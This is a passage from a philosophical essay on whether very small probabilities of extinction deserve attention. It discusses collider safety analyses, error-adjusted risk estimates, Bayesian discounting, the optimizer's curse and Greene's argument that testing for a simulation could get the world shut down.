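A risk can reach Lewis's threshold even if no one person's contribution to reducing it does. Suppose the machines have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and a scientist could spend her career reducing that chance by one part in a thousand. The probability that her work saves humanity is then one in a billion, a thousand times below the threshold. If she had the same proportional effect on a 1% risk, the probability would be one in 100,000.

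Astronomers are in the same position. A telescope that halved a one-in-a-million risk would have one chance in two million of saving humanity, and if a thousand people built it, each person's share of that chance would be about one in two billion. Anyone who thinks they are right to build it for this reason already accepts acting on chances well below one in a million. So does anyone who votes in a large national election in the hope of deciding it. These examples support a lower threshold than the one Lewis proposes, which may be why he calls his conservative.

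### Are the precautions cheap, and are they right?

Voting may take an hour and a pilot's briefing a few minutes. Even NEO Surveyor's $300 million is less than a dollar for each American. Precedents for small sacrifices support only other small sacrifices. If the only precaution against the machines were to give up a useful branch of chemistry, our search for asteroids would be a poor reason to do it.

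Regulators sometimes state how much they would pay to prevent a death. The advisory committee that wrote the 1980 nuclear proposal wanted plants to make improvements beyond the basic goals if these cost no more than $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death. It also gave slightly more weight to early deaths when many happened in one accident. The committee took very improbable accidents seriously but still expected precautions against them to stop being worthwhile above some cost.

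A common practice can be a mistake. Lewis admits that we may insure ourselves too heavily, that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough money to be worth a disaster or two a year, and that people may be more involved in politics than they should be. As with asteroids, he would attribute these mistakes to miscalculation rather than to acting on small probabilities. But people also have motives that don't involve such calculations. Many vote because they feel it is their duty, and an airline has to worry about its reputation. If these are their real reasons, their behaviour is little evidence of whether a small chance of a great benefit is worth pursuing.

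The examples still work against the claim that a one-in-a-million chance is never worth thinking about, because anyone who believes it would also have to consider the pilot's briefing pointless. They are much less useful for showing how much we should spend on preventing extinction.

### The collider and the asteroid test

People also use comparisons between risks to argue that a danger is acceptable. In the late 1990s, some members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might destroy the Earth. The scenario physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Stable strange matter would have to exist, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and the collider would have to make one. If that strangelet survived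 being slowed down by ordinary matter, it might fuse with atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists generally found the arguments against the first three steps convincing.

Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If dangerous strangelets were easy to make, the strangelets from those collisions should already have destroyed the Moon or a noticeable number of stars. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to derive a maximum risk of one in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon and got maximums from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

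Both groups at first suggested that these limits were reassuring on their own. Kent disagreed. He accepted that the true risk might be zero, since the figures were upper limits and not estimates, but he thought that a limit can reassure us only if we would accept a risk that large. Dar and colleagues had claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so a risk of one in 50 million per period would mean a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. In their first draft, Busza and colleagues had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, and said that their theoretical arguments were compelling without the limits.

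Kent then multiplied the limits by the world's population of about six billion. A risk of one in 50 million becomes 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 becomes 60,000. He argued that the government would never have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, whatever the benefits to physics. Risk analysts usually assume that society should be averse to risk, and on that assumption a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, thought it "absurd" to multiply the numbers this way.

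From the same multiplication, Kent derived criteria for an acceptable risk:

- To keep the expected deaths well below one, the probability must be well below 1/6,000,000,000, or about 1.6 in ten billion.
- British guidelines for nuclear waste told operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million per year. If an accident would kill about five people, that is 0.000005 expected deaths per year. Dividing by six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone.
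- If future lives count too, and the population is ten times that in Bostrom's conservative scenario, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times the number of people alive, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year.

The second limit is close to the 2.5 in a quadrillion implied by Price's comparison with aviation, and the third depends on the disputed view that the absence of future people is a loss. Kent doubts the objection that limits like these would halt scientific progress, because he thinks more research before the experiment could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limits on the collider's risk. He partly accepts another objection, that he ignores the benefits of taking a risk. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he points out that benefits can at most justify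 a risk, not make it negligible.

Some of the people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent takes to be about one in a billion per year. A stricter version requires the artificial risk to be far smaller. The limit from Dar and colleagues is two in a billion per year, so it narrowly fails even the lenient version. The weakest limit from Busza and colleagues is a thousand times too high, but their strongest passes easily.

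Kent doesn't see why one risk should justify another that we could easily avoid, though he knows thoughtful people who find this kind of test reasonable. Almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but we would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year just because their deaths hardly showed in the statistics. The test also relies on the assumption that we can't do anything about asteroids or that their risk is tolerable, but people were already working on ways to stop them when he wrote.

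### Acting on a risk and tolerating it

Lewis and the supporters of the asteroid test draw opposite conclusions from the same asteroid and the same probability. Lewis argues that because we search for asteroids, we should take other risks of that size seriously, while supporters of the test argue that because we live with the asteroid danger, we can live with another like it. Both observations are true, since Congress is paying for a new telescope, yet roughly half of the asteroids that NASA was supposed to find by 2020 are still missing from its catalogue.

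To decide whether to reduce a risk or tolerate it, we need to know what reducing it would cost, and British regulators build this into their rules. The UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") says that a risk in the tolerable range is acceptable only if the operator clearly demonstrates that reducing it further would not be reasonably practicable. Under this principle, an operator could not defend a new risk simply by showing that it was no greater than an old one.

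Like Parfit's nuclear engineer, physicists who run a collider create any danger themselves. If one experiment is as risky as the asteroid, it doubles the total risk, and a thousand such experiments would expose people to a thousand times the natural risk. This is a reason to be stricter with gray goo than with asteroids, since people would have to build the self-replicating machines.

The asteroid test doesn't support leaving improbable catastrophes out of the calculation, because nobody can apply it without estimating the probability and comparing it with something. Arthur Compton, one of the scientists in charge of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it was slightly less. Kent could find no calculation to support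 that number, and the physicist Hans Bethe believed that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. But if Compton meant what he said, he considered a chance of almost three in a million of ending life on Earth, which is above Lewis's threshold, and accepted it.

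## Are two one-in-a-million estimates really equal?

Compton's estimate of three in a million is close to the asteroid estimate of one in a million per century, but only the asteroid estimate is based on a record of past impacts. An estimate for the self-replicating machines would be more like Compton's, because there are no past cases to count. Someone would have to judge whether such machines are possible, whether anyone will build them, whether they could escape and whether people could stop them.

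We also know that asteroids exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts them with suspected risks that may not exist, and quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote that in such cases "there is only one 'trial.'" Suppose a chemist thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the machines are possible and, if they are, a one-in-a-thousand chance that they cause a disaster this century. Her credence in the disaster is one in a million, the same as for the asteroid. But if both disasters could recur, the asteroid would strike about once in a million centuries, while the machines would escape either about once in a thousand centuries or never.

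A critic of the equal-probability argument could use this difference in two ways. She could say that the machine figure is probably wrong, so the two risks are not equally probable and premise 2 fails. Or she could accept that both probabilities are one in a million and still give more weight to the well-supported one, which means rejecting premise 3. Most arguments about weak estimates are of the first kind.

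### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and calculate that its probability is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we should not simply adopt that number. The scientists have calculated how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

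P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if there is one. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the scientists would most likely have made a mistake. The same is true when they conclude that something is impossible, because P(X) need not be zero even if their P(X|A) is.

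The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are high. Adding one in a million to a 10% risk changes almost nothing, and a house fire isn't bad enough for a one-in-a-million increase in its probability to matter.

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a starting point for estimating how often scientific arguments are flawed. About six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but one statistical model put the rate at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher, although Ord and colleagues accept that it may be lower in the hard sciences.

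They also divide the possible errors into three kinds, with an example of each:

- The background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- The model may leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.
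- The arithmetic may be wrong. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on their getting the sums right.

An argument is sound only if it passes all three tests. If it has a 99.9% chance of passing each one, the chance that it contains a flaw is about 0.3%.

One objection is that extra doubt could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general. But when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

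### Applying the formula to asteroids and machines

The formula can give different final estimates for two risks that start with the same number. The asteroid has a calculated risk of one in a million per century. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this calculation is flawed. Newberry reports that humanity's long survival suggests a total natural extinction risk below about one in 870 per century. Even if the asteroid risk were that high when the calculation is flawed, this possibility would add only about one in a million, bringing the final estimate to about two in a million.

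Nobody has built the machines, so our long survival doesn't limit how high their risk could be, as it does for the asteroid. Suppose an engineer calculates that their risk is also one in a million, but we think there is a 10% chance he has made a mistake and a 1% chance of disaster if he has. The final figure is then about one in a thousand, more than four hundred times the final figure for the asteroid.

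Doubt can also lower the machine estimate. Suppose we put the risk at one in a million only because of an argument that the machines are dangerous. If that argument has a 90% chance of being worthless, and we would put the risk at one in a billion without it, the estimate falls to about one in ten million. So whether doubt raises or lowers an estimate depends on what we would have believed without the argument, and people are likely to disagree about that too.

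### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues used the formula on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator built at CERN to produce more energetic collisions than any before it. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis with three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would quickly evaporate.
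2. If black holes were stable, those made by cosmic rays could have left the Earth unharmed while the collider's threatened it only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that they could not.
3. Even a stable, uncharged black hole would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars.

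Each argument covers the possibility that the previous ones fail. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But the same physicists wrote all three, and a mistake in basic physics might affect more than one, so the real chance could be much higher. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but still thought it left too much doubt.

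Ord and colleagues asked how small that doubt would have to be. The world then had about 6.5 billion people. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be no higher than 1,000/6,500,000,000, or about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15%. They thought that it would be overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and that the safety report should not be the final word.

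"Probing the Improbable" stresses that its numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is mistaken. A physicist might reply that even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake, many other unlikely things would have to be true for the Earth to be in danger. If she put that chance at one in a million and kept the paper's other numbers, the expected deaths would be 0.65, and the risk from the collider would easily be acceptable. We know from the formula which number we need, but we may be no better at estimating it than we were at estimating the original risk.

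The safety case for the earlier collider at Brookhaven shows that experts can easily overlook a flaw, though a flaw may tell us little about the danger. Dar and colleagues needed about thirty steps to reach their limit of two in a billion per year. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the limit itself. The reasoning did have a gap. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but any observer must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, however, they arrived at a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, two thousand times lower than Dar and colleagues' limit.

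Ord and colleagues want risk assessors to produce robust estimates that would survive errors in theory, model or calculation. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for independent arguments for the same conclusion, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real. They do not claim that small probabilities are always unreliable, since lottery operators routinely calculate them.

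### Marking down large claims

Doubt about a safety calculation usually raises the risk we should estimate, while doubt about a claim that a project would do enormous good usually lowers the value we should expect from it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the second point in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He criticises, among others, people who think that charities working against human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success, multiplied by the value of humanity, gives a huge number.

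His remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which combines an estimate with what we believed before we saw it and gives the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. One of his examples is a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average rating of 3.66 stars out of five. A beer with three real reviews of five stars then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70, so it ranks higher despite its lower average rating.

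For charities, Karnofsky uses bell curves. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Someone now estimates that a particular action is worth X units, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. To combine the two, we weight each by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

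adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.5 at X = 1, about 0.1 at X = 10, and about 0.001 at X = 1,000. It falls as the claim becomes more extravagant, provided that the claim's uncertainty grows too. Pascal's mugger would therefore weaken his case by raising his offer. Karnofsky thinks that people who try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the mugger's claim is false still discount it far too little.

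The result depends on the choice of bell curve. With a standard deviation of one, the curve is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high at zero as at ten, so it practically rules out an action worth ten units before anyone looks at the evidence. Other starting beliefs give exceptional actions a much higher probability. Suppose one project in a thousand does 10,000 times as much good as an ordinary one, and an evaluator is ten times as likely to call such a project exceptional as to call an ordinary one exceptional. After a favourable evaluation, the odds that the project is exceptional are 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The evaluator is still probably wrong, but the project's expected value is about a hundred times that of an ordinary one.

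Karnofsky acknowledges that the right starting belief is hard to choose. We could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Similarly, if we compare the machines with all the technologies that somebody once expected to destroy the world, their risk looks tiny, because none of those technologies has done so. If we compare them with organisms that spread out of control in a new environment, the risk looks larger, though the harm still falls well short of extinction. Karnofsky believes that such adjustments rarely work as explicit calculations, and he trusts the intuitions behind his approach more than the formulas.

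It would also be a mistake for the chemist to lower her one-in-a-million figure because doomsday predictions have a poor record if she had already allowed for that record in reaching it. The adjustment helps determine her final credence, and we need a separate argument to treat that credence differently from an equal one. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent just because they produce the same expected value. But its proposed alternative is also meant to approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning, so its objection is to how people reach the number.

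### The optimizer's curse

Even estimates that are right on average become misleading when somebody picks out the highest, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of one in a million, and a careful researcher estimates all of them. She is as likely to guess too high as too low, and about two thirds of her estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest of the ten will typically be around thirty times too high, and with a hundred risks the highest will be around three hundred times too high. If her typical error is a factor of a hundred, the highest of a hundred estimates will be around one in ten, even though the true probability of each risk is still one in a million.

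The curse favours speculative risks. If astronomers know the asteroid risk to within a factor of two, their estimate can't rise far by accident, while a guess about machines can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A list ranked by estimated probability is therefore likely to have badly understood risks at the top. (It may have others near the bottom that deserve more attention than they get.)

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) reports that Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, also recommended Bayesian adjustment as the solution. The size of the adjustment should depend on how the researcher chose the risk. It should be large if she examined a hundred possibilities and reported only the most alarming. If she chose gray goo because it is famous, the curse alone gives no reason to lower her estimate, although choosing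 a risk for its fame may introduce a different bias. Someone who searches for risks that just reach one in a million, to compare them with asteroids, will tend to find ones she has overestimated.

### Probabilities without arguments

Thorstad's more basic complaint is that people often assign a probability without arguing for it. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025) calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone makes a bold claim about the future, and a critic objects that it is implausible and poorly supported. The defender replies that even a 1% chance of its being true would be enough, but doesn't explain why the chance should be as high as 1%.

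One of the ideas Thorstad criticizes is the time of perils hypothesis. The versions that support the largest estimates combine several claims: existential risk is now 10% to 20% per century, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even of one in 100,000.

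In the simple model, the value of the future depends heavily on how likely we think the risk is to fall. If the risk is now 20% per century, a 1% credence that it will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 makes the future about a hundred times as valuable, while a one-in-a-billion credence adds almost nothing.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied under a repost of the essay that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who roughly share his starting beliefs. He had been answering an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, and he thinks showing that they are inconclusive is not enough to remove the high stakes. He is right, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate the calculation. But this doesn't give us the reason Thorstad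 was asking for to choose 1% over one in a billion.

Thorstad believes that bold claims about the long-term future should start with very low probabilities, because they have countless rivals and most of these claims can't be true together. At most a hundred incompatible futures can each have a 1% chance. The argument is weaker against a one-in-a-million estimate for the machines, because a million incompatible futures can each have that chance. It still counts against a very detailed story about how gray goo will destroy the world, because such a story has far more than a million rivals.

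He also warns that each repetition of the gambit lowers the expected value. Suppose the case for some project needs eight doubtful premises, and its defender gives each a 1% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all eight are true is then 10⁻¹⁶, which reduces the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's conservative scenario to a single expected life. Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² lives would still leave 10³⁶ expected lives, unless that estimate is itself in doubt.

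Thorstad's complaint also applies to the one-in-a-million estimate for gray goo. Someone with no evidence about gray goo could just as easily have written one in a billion. Premise 2 would then be false, and a comparison with asteroids would give her no reason to worry.

### Does robustness matter more than size?

Commenting on Lewis's essay, Chappell also proposed that a small probability is Pascalian only if it is poorly supported, however small it is. As in Parfit's voting example, he thought a vote equally worthwhile in an electorate of any size, so long as the chance of deciding the result shrinks only in proportion as the electorate grows. Similarly, if good statistical models of asteroids showed that a new tracking programme had one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction, he would take the calculation at face value. No such model supports the claim made by Pascal's mugger, and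 any probability we assign to it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

This explains why the pilot's briefing and the mugger's promise seem so different, but it doesn't justify taking the asteroid risk seriously while dismissing the risk from machines. Chappell proposed that a probability isn't Pascalian if it is either well supported or not ridiculously small, and he thought one in a million was large enough to qualify on size alone. If the risk from machines really has that probability, it qualifies even without robust support.

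Lewis replied that he shared the intuition but would prefer to deal with it quantitatively. Someone who finds a risk outlandish should start from a sceptical position or discount the estimate for its distance from solid evidence, which might reduce it by several orders of magnitude. She should then take the result at face value. If she starts with one in a thousand for the machines and lowers it to one in a million because so little is known about them, she has already accounted for her doubts. Dismissing the risk because the estimate is shaky would count them twice.

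Lewis's answer assumes that she can turn her doubts into a number, and the size of the discount may be as uncertain as the original estimate. But a numerical discount is still more informative than a label, because two people who discount the same figure by factors of 10 and 10,000 can see how much they disagree and ask each other why.

These authors often have AI in mind. Lewis says that most people who work on existential risks, himself included, think those risks are much more likely than an airliner crash, so they don't need an argument about one-in-a-million chances. Price gives no probability of his own and takes no side on whether AI threatens humanity, but he argues that people who dismiss the danger should ask how likely they are to be wrong. In effect, he is asking them for P(not A), with the sceptic's case as the argument. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Greaves and William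 MacAskill suggest that it is plausible to have a credence of at least one in 100,000 that a well-spent $1 billion would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad thinks the claim that AI is a significant near-term threat starts out implausible and still lacks enough evidence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) complain that existential risk researchers haven't established how to compare risks with different amounts of evidence, and that they neglect methods from other fields of risk assessment. Price's argument is a good reply to anyone who is certain that AI is harmless, but it can't settle whether the probability is 10% or one in a million.

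### Aversion to unknown probabilities

All these corrections change the probability. Someone might instead make every correction, end with one in a million for both risks, and still treat them differently because she dislikes acting on probabilities she doesn't know. This is the only one of these positions that challenges premise 3.

The usual illustration has two urns, each holding a hundred balls. The first contains fifty red balls and fifty black ones, and the second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you draw a red ball. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it if the prize is for a black ball. People who choose the first urn both times are avoiding the unknown proportion itself, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. If they were avoiding the second urn because they thought it held fewer red balls than black,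 they would choose it when black wins.

Some philosophers go further and deny that we always have a precise credence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and on this view a reasonable person might have a range instead, such as 10% to 80%. If credences about the machines are also ranges, premise 2 has no clear meaning, because a range from one in a billion to one in a thousand is neither equal to one in a million nor different from it.

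A person who gives a range of probabilities still has to make decisions, and judging each choice by its worst case can cost her money. Suppose she puts the probability that the next object is toothpaste between 10% and 80%. She is offered a bet that wins $30 if the object is toothpaste and loses $20 if it isn't. In the worst case, 10%, she would expect to lose $15. She is also offered the opposite bet, which wins $30 if the object isn't toothpaste and loses $20 if it is. The worst case is now 80%, and she would expect to lose $10. She refuses both bets, although together they would have earned her a certain $10. She can avoid this by considering the two bets as a package, but we seldom know which offers are coming.

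Aversion to unknown probabilities also may not favour the asteroid. Suppose a cautious person thinks the risk from the machines could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand, but is confident that the asteroid risk is one in a million. In the worst case, the machines are a thousand times as dangerous as the asteroid, so if she has equally reliable precautions against both, she should deal with the machines first. Her caution favours the asteroid only if the unknown probability is the chance that a precaution will work. For example, a telescope might be certain to halve the asteroid risk, while an untested defence against the machines could, in the worst case, do nothing.

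## Must every equally probable catastrophe be included?

Suppose a person makes all these corrections and still concludes that gray goo is as likely as the asteroid to wipe out humanity. The equal-probability test requires her to include it. According to the symmetry objection, the same reasoning lets in far too much:

1. The asteroid is rightly included.
2. Only a risk's probability and stakes determine whether it should be included.
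3. So every catastrophe with the same probability and stakes as the asteroid should be included.
4. Some of those catastrophes are absurd, and nobody should have to consider them.
5. So either the asteroid doesn't belong on the list, or something besides probability and stakes matters.

*My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes a similar complaint that the journalist Dylan Matthews made in 2015. Matthews imagined a wizard who announces that humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. If a minute chance of saving 10⁵² future lives outweighs fighting poverty, you should pay the wizard too, so "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". Matthews gave the wizard a chance of 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the case close to Pascal's mugging. The symmetry objection needs an absurd catastrophe that really is as likely as the asteroid, but it doesn't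 need such a tiny chance or such a huge payoff.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) describes a more general problem with the common argument that we shouldn't do something because it could lead to disaster. Anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war. He warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against choosing the ones that support what we already believed. An advocate who compares gray goo with asteroids, but never makes the same comparison for risks she finds silly, is open to the second criticism.

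### Greene's case against simulation experiments

Greene's paper on simulation science details a strange risk. Greene argues that if we successfully tested whether our universe is a computer simulation, the simulators might shut us down. Physicists at the University of Washington proposed such a test in 2012. If the simulators have finite resources, their program would have to divide space and time into small steps, which might leave a trace in the most energetic cosmic rays.

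He starts from Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns "ancestor simulations", detailed simulations of a civilisation's own past. Bostrom holds that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors want to, or we are probably living in one. Bostrom assumes that simulated people could be conscious, and that if simulated worlds like ours greatly outnumber real ones, we probably live in a simulated one. He suggests dividing our confidence roughly equally among the three possibilities, which makes the probability that we live in a simulation about one in three.

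Greene suggests that historians might run ancestor simulations to learn what caused the First World War. They could simulate the period many times with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. If the people in one simulation discovered that they were simulated and began to behave differently, the historians could no longer learn much about the war from it. They could try to repair it, but programmers today usually find it simpler and safer to stop a faulty program and start again. Greene acknowledges that this is speculation. Simulators who wanted entertainment might enjoy the surprise, and some researchers might be studying this kind of discovery. But he thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment.

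Greene also thinks the physicists have little to gain. If they find nothing unusual, they will have learned almost nothing, because a good enough simulation could produce any observation. Only a positive result would be important, and that result might kill everyone. He compares the test to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Philosophers can safely keep discussing the question, since people in an unsimulated world would have the same discussions, but only a simulated world could contain the evidence the physicists are looking for.

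Finally, Greene imagines a proposal for the Large Hadron Collider with the same probabilities and payoffs. The experiment is very unlikely to find anything interesting, but if it does, it will reveal a shocking truth about the universe and may destroy the universe. He thinks people might not tolerate this experiment, and he suspects they judge the cosmic-ray test differently because simulations sound like science fiction.

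This equal-probability argument uses our refusal to run a dangerous collider as its precedent. Greene supports the precedent by pointing out that if the collider's safety review had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, only extreme benefits could have justified going ahead. But 0.001% is one in 100,000, ten times the asteroid risk. Someone could agree with him about the collider and still be unsure about a one-in-a-million chance. He doesn't estimate the probability that the cosmic-ray test would end the world, so we can't yet use the comparison to decide whether to include it.

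### How likely is a shutdown?

The test would end the world only if we live in a simulation, the test reveals it, and the simulators respond by shutting us down. The probability is therefore

P(shutdown) = P(simulation) × P(discovery, if simulation) × P(shutdown, if discovery)

Estimates of the first factor vary widely. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls simulation hypotheses "very surprising", but reports that David Chalmers, another philosopher, gives them a probability of about 25%. Take Chalmers's estimate, and add two invented figures: a one-in-a-thousand chance that the test succeeds, and a 0.4% chance of a shutdown if it does. The probability of a shutdown is then 0.25 × 0.001 × 0.004, or one in a million. So a person who accepts Chalmers's estimate can be almost certain that the test will find nothing, and that the simulators wouldn't shut us down if it found something, and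 still arrive at the same probability as for the asteroid. If she puts the chance that we live in a simulation at one in a million, the result falls to four in a trillion.

Scott Alexander's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) gives several reasons for lowering the other two factors. It responds to a *New York Times* article that made Greene's argument. Alexander reasons that simulators who can run a whole universe can also monitor it, so they would know about the experiment years in advance and could fake the result. They would probably have met the same problem in thousands of other simulations and fixed it. And if every civilisation eventually wonders whether it is simulated, simulators who destroyed each world at that point would never learn what happens next.

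These are good reasons to think a shutdown is unlikely, but they have to be very convincing to make its probability negligible. Suppose a reader would otherwise have put the probability at one in a million. If she is 99% sure that Alexander's reasoning removes the danger completely, she should still put it at one in 100 million.

Another reason for a lower estimate comes from Greene's own paper, which also argues against building ancestor simulations. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. The simulated Margarets can't tell that they are simulated, and the program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run the program herself. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the real Margaret and −1 if she isn't. Not running it has a value of 0. If q is the probability that she is simulated,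 given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is negative whenever q is above one half. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so if she decides to run the program, she should expect that millions of copies have made the same decision and that she is almost certainly one of them. Then q is close to 1 and she should leave the program alone. (This follows from evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what choosing it would tell you about your situation. The rival causal theory considers only what the act would bring about, and Greene thinks it may give no stable answer here.)

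Greene suggests that humanity may be in a similar position and should perhaps never create ancestor simulations. But if other civilisations reason the same way, there will be few such simulations, and we are probably not in one. He accepts this consequence, but it makes the cosmic-ray test safer, so a stronger argument against simulation technology weakens his argument against the test.

### The "bad company" objection

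Greene considers a version of the symmetry objection to his argument about simulation technology. One reason simulators might shut down a world that builds its own simulations is the extra work for their computer. But every advanced technology adds to that work, and so do population growth and the exploration of other planets. If we should avoid ancestor simulations because they use up the simulators' computing power, should we stop all these things too?

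He grants that other technologies may carry some risk of termination, but argues that ancestor simulations are different because each one can contain further simulations, which can contain others, and so on. Unless somebody stops this nesting, the demand for computing power has no limit. Even a giant computer that proves theorems, or one that simulates billions of blissful people, needs a limited amount of computing power that the simulators could in principle predict. He concludes that ancestor simulations are at least more dangerous than the other technologies.

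This is a reason to rank simulation technology first, but not to leave out the others. Even a limited demand for computing power can exceed what the simulators are willing to supply. If the giant theorem-prover has a one-in-a-million chance of getting us shut down, the equal-probability test requires us to include it, even if ancestor simulations are a hundred times as dangerous.

The reply also doesn't help with the cosmic-ray test, since a detector uses hardly any computing power. The danger of that test is that a discovery would spoil the simulators' data, and many other events might do that too. We don't know what the simulators are studying. If it is the history of political systems, an unexpected revolution could be what they want to see, or it could make the run worthless. Greene can answer that a revolution could also happen in an unsimulated world, whereas proof of being simulated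 could not. The test is therefore more likely to spoil the data than most events are, but those events still carry some risk.

### Accepting the strange risk or dropping the familiar one

One way to answer the symmetry objection is to deny step 4 and accept that we should consider the strange risks. Bostrom does this in his list of sudden extinctions, where he ranks the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in above gray goo (sixth) and an asteroid or comet impact (tenth). He leaves out supernovae, supervolcanoes and "various religious doomsday scenarios" because they seem too unlikely to wipe us out.

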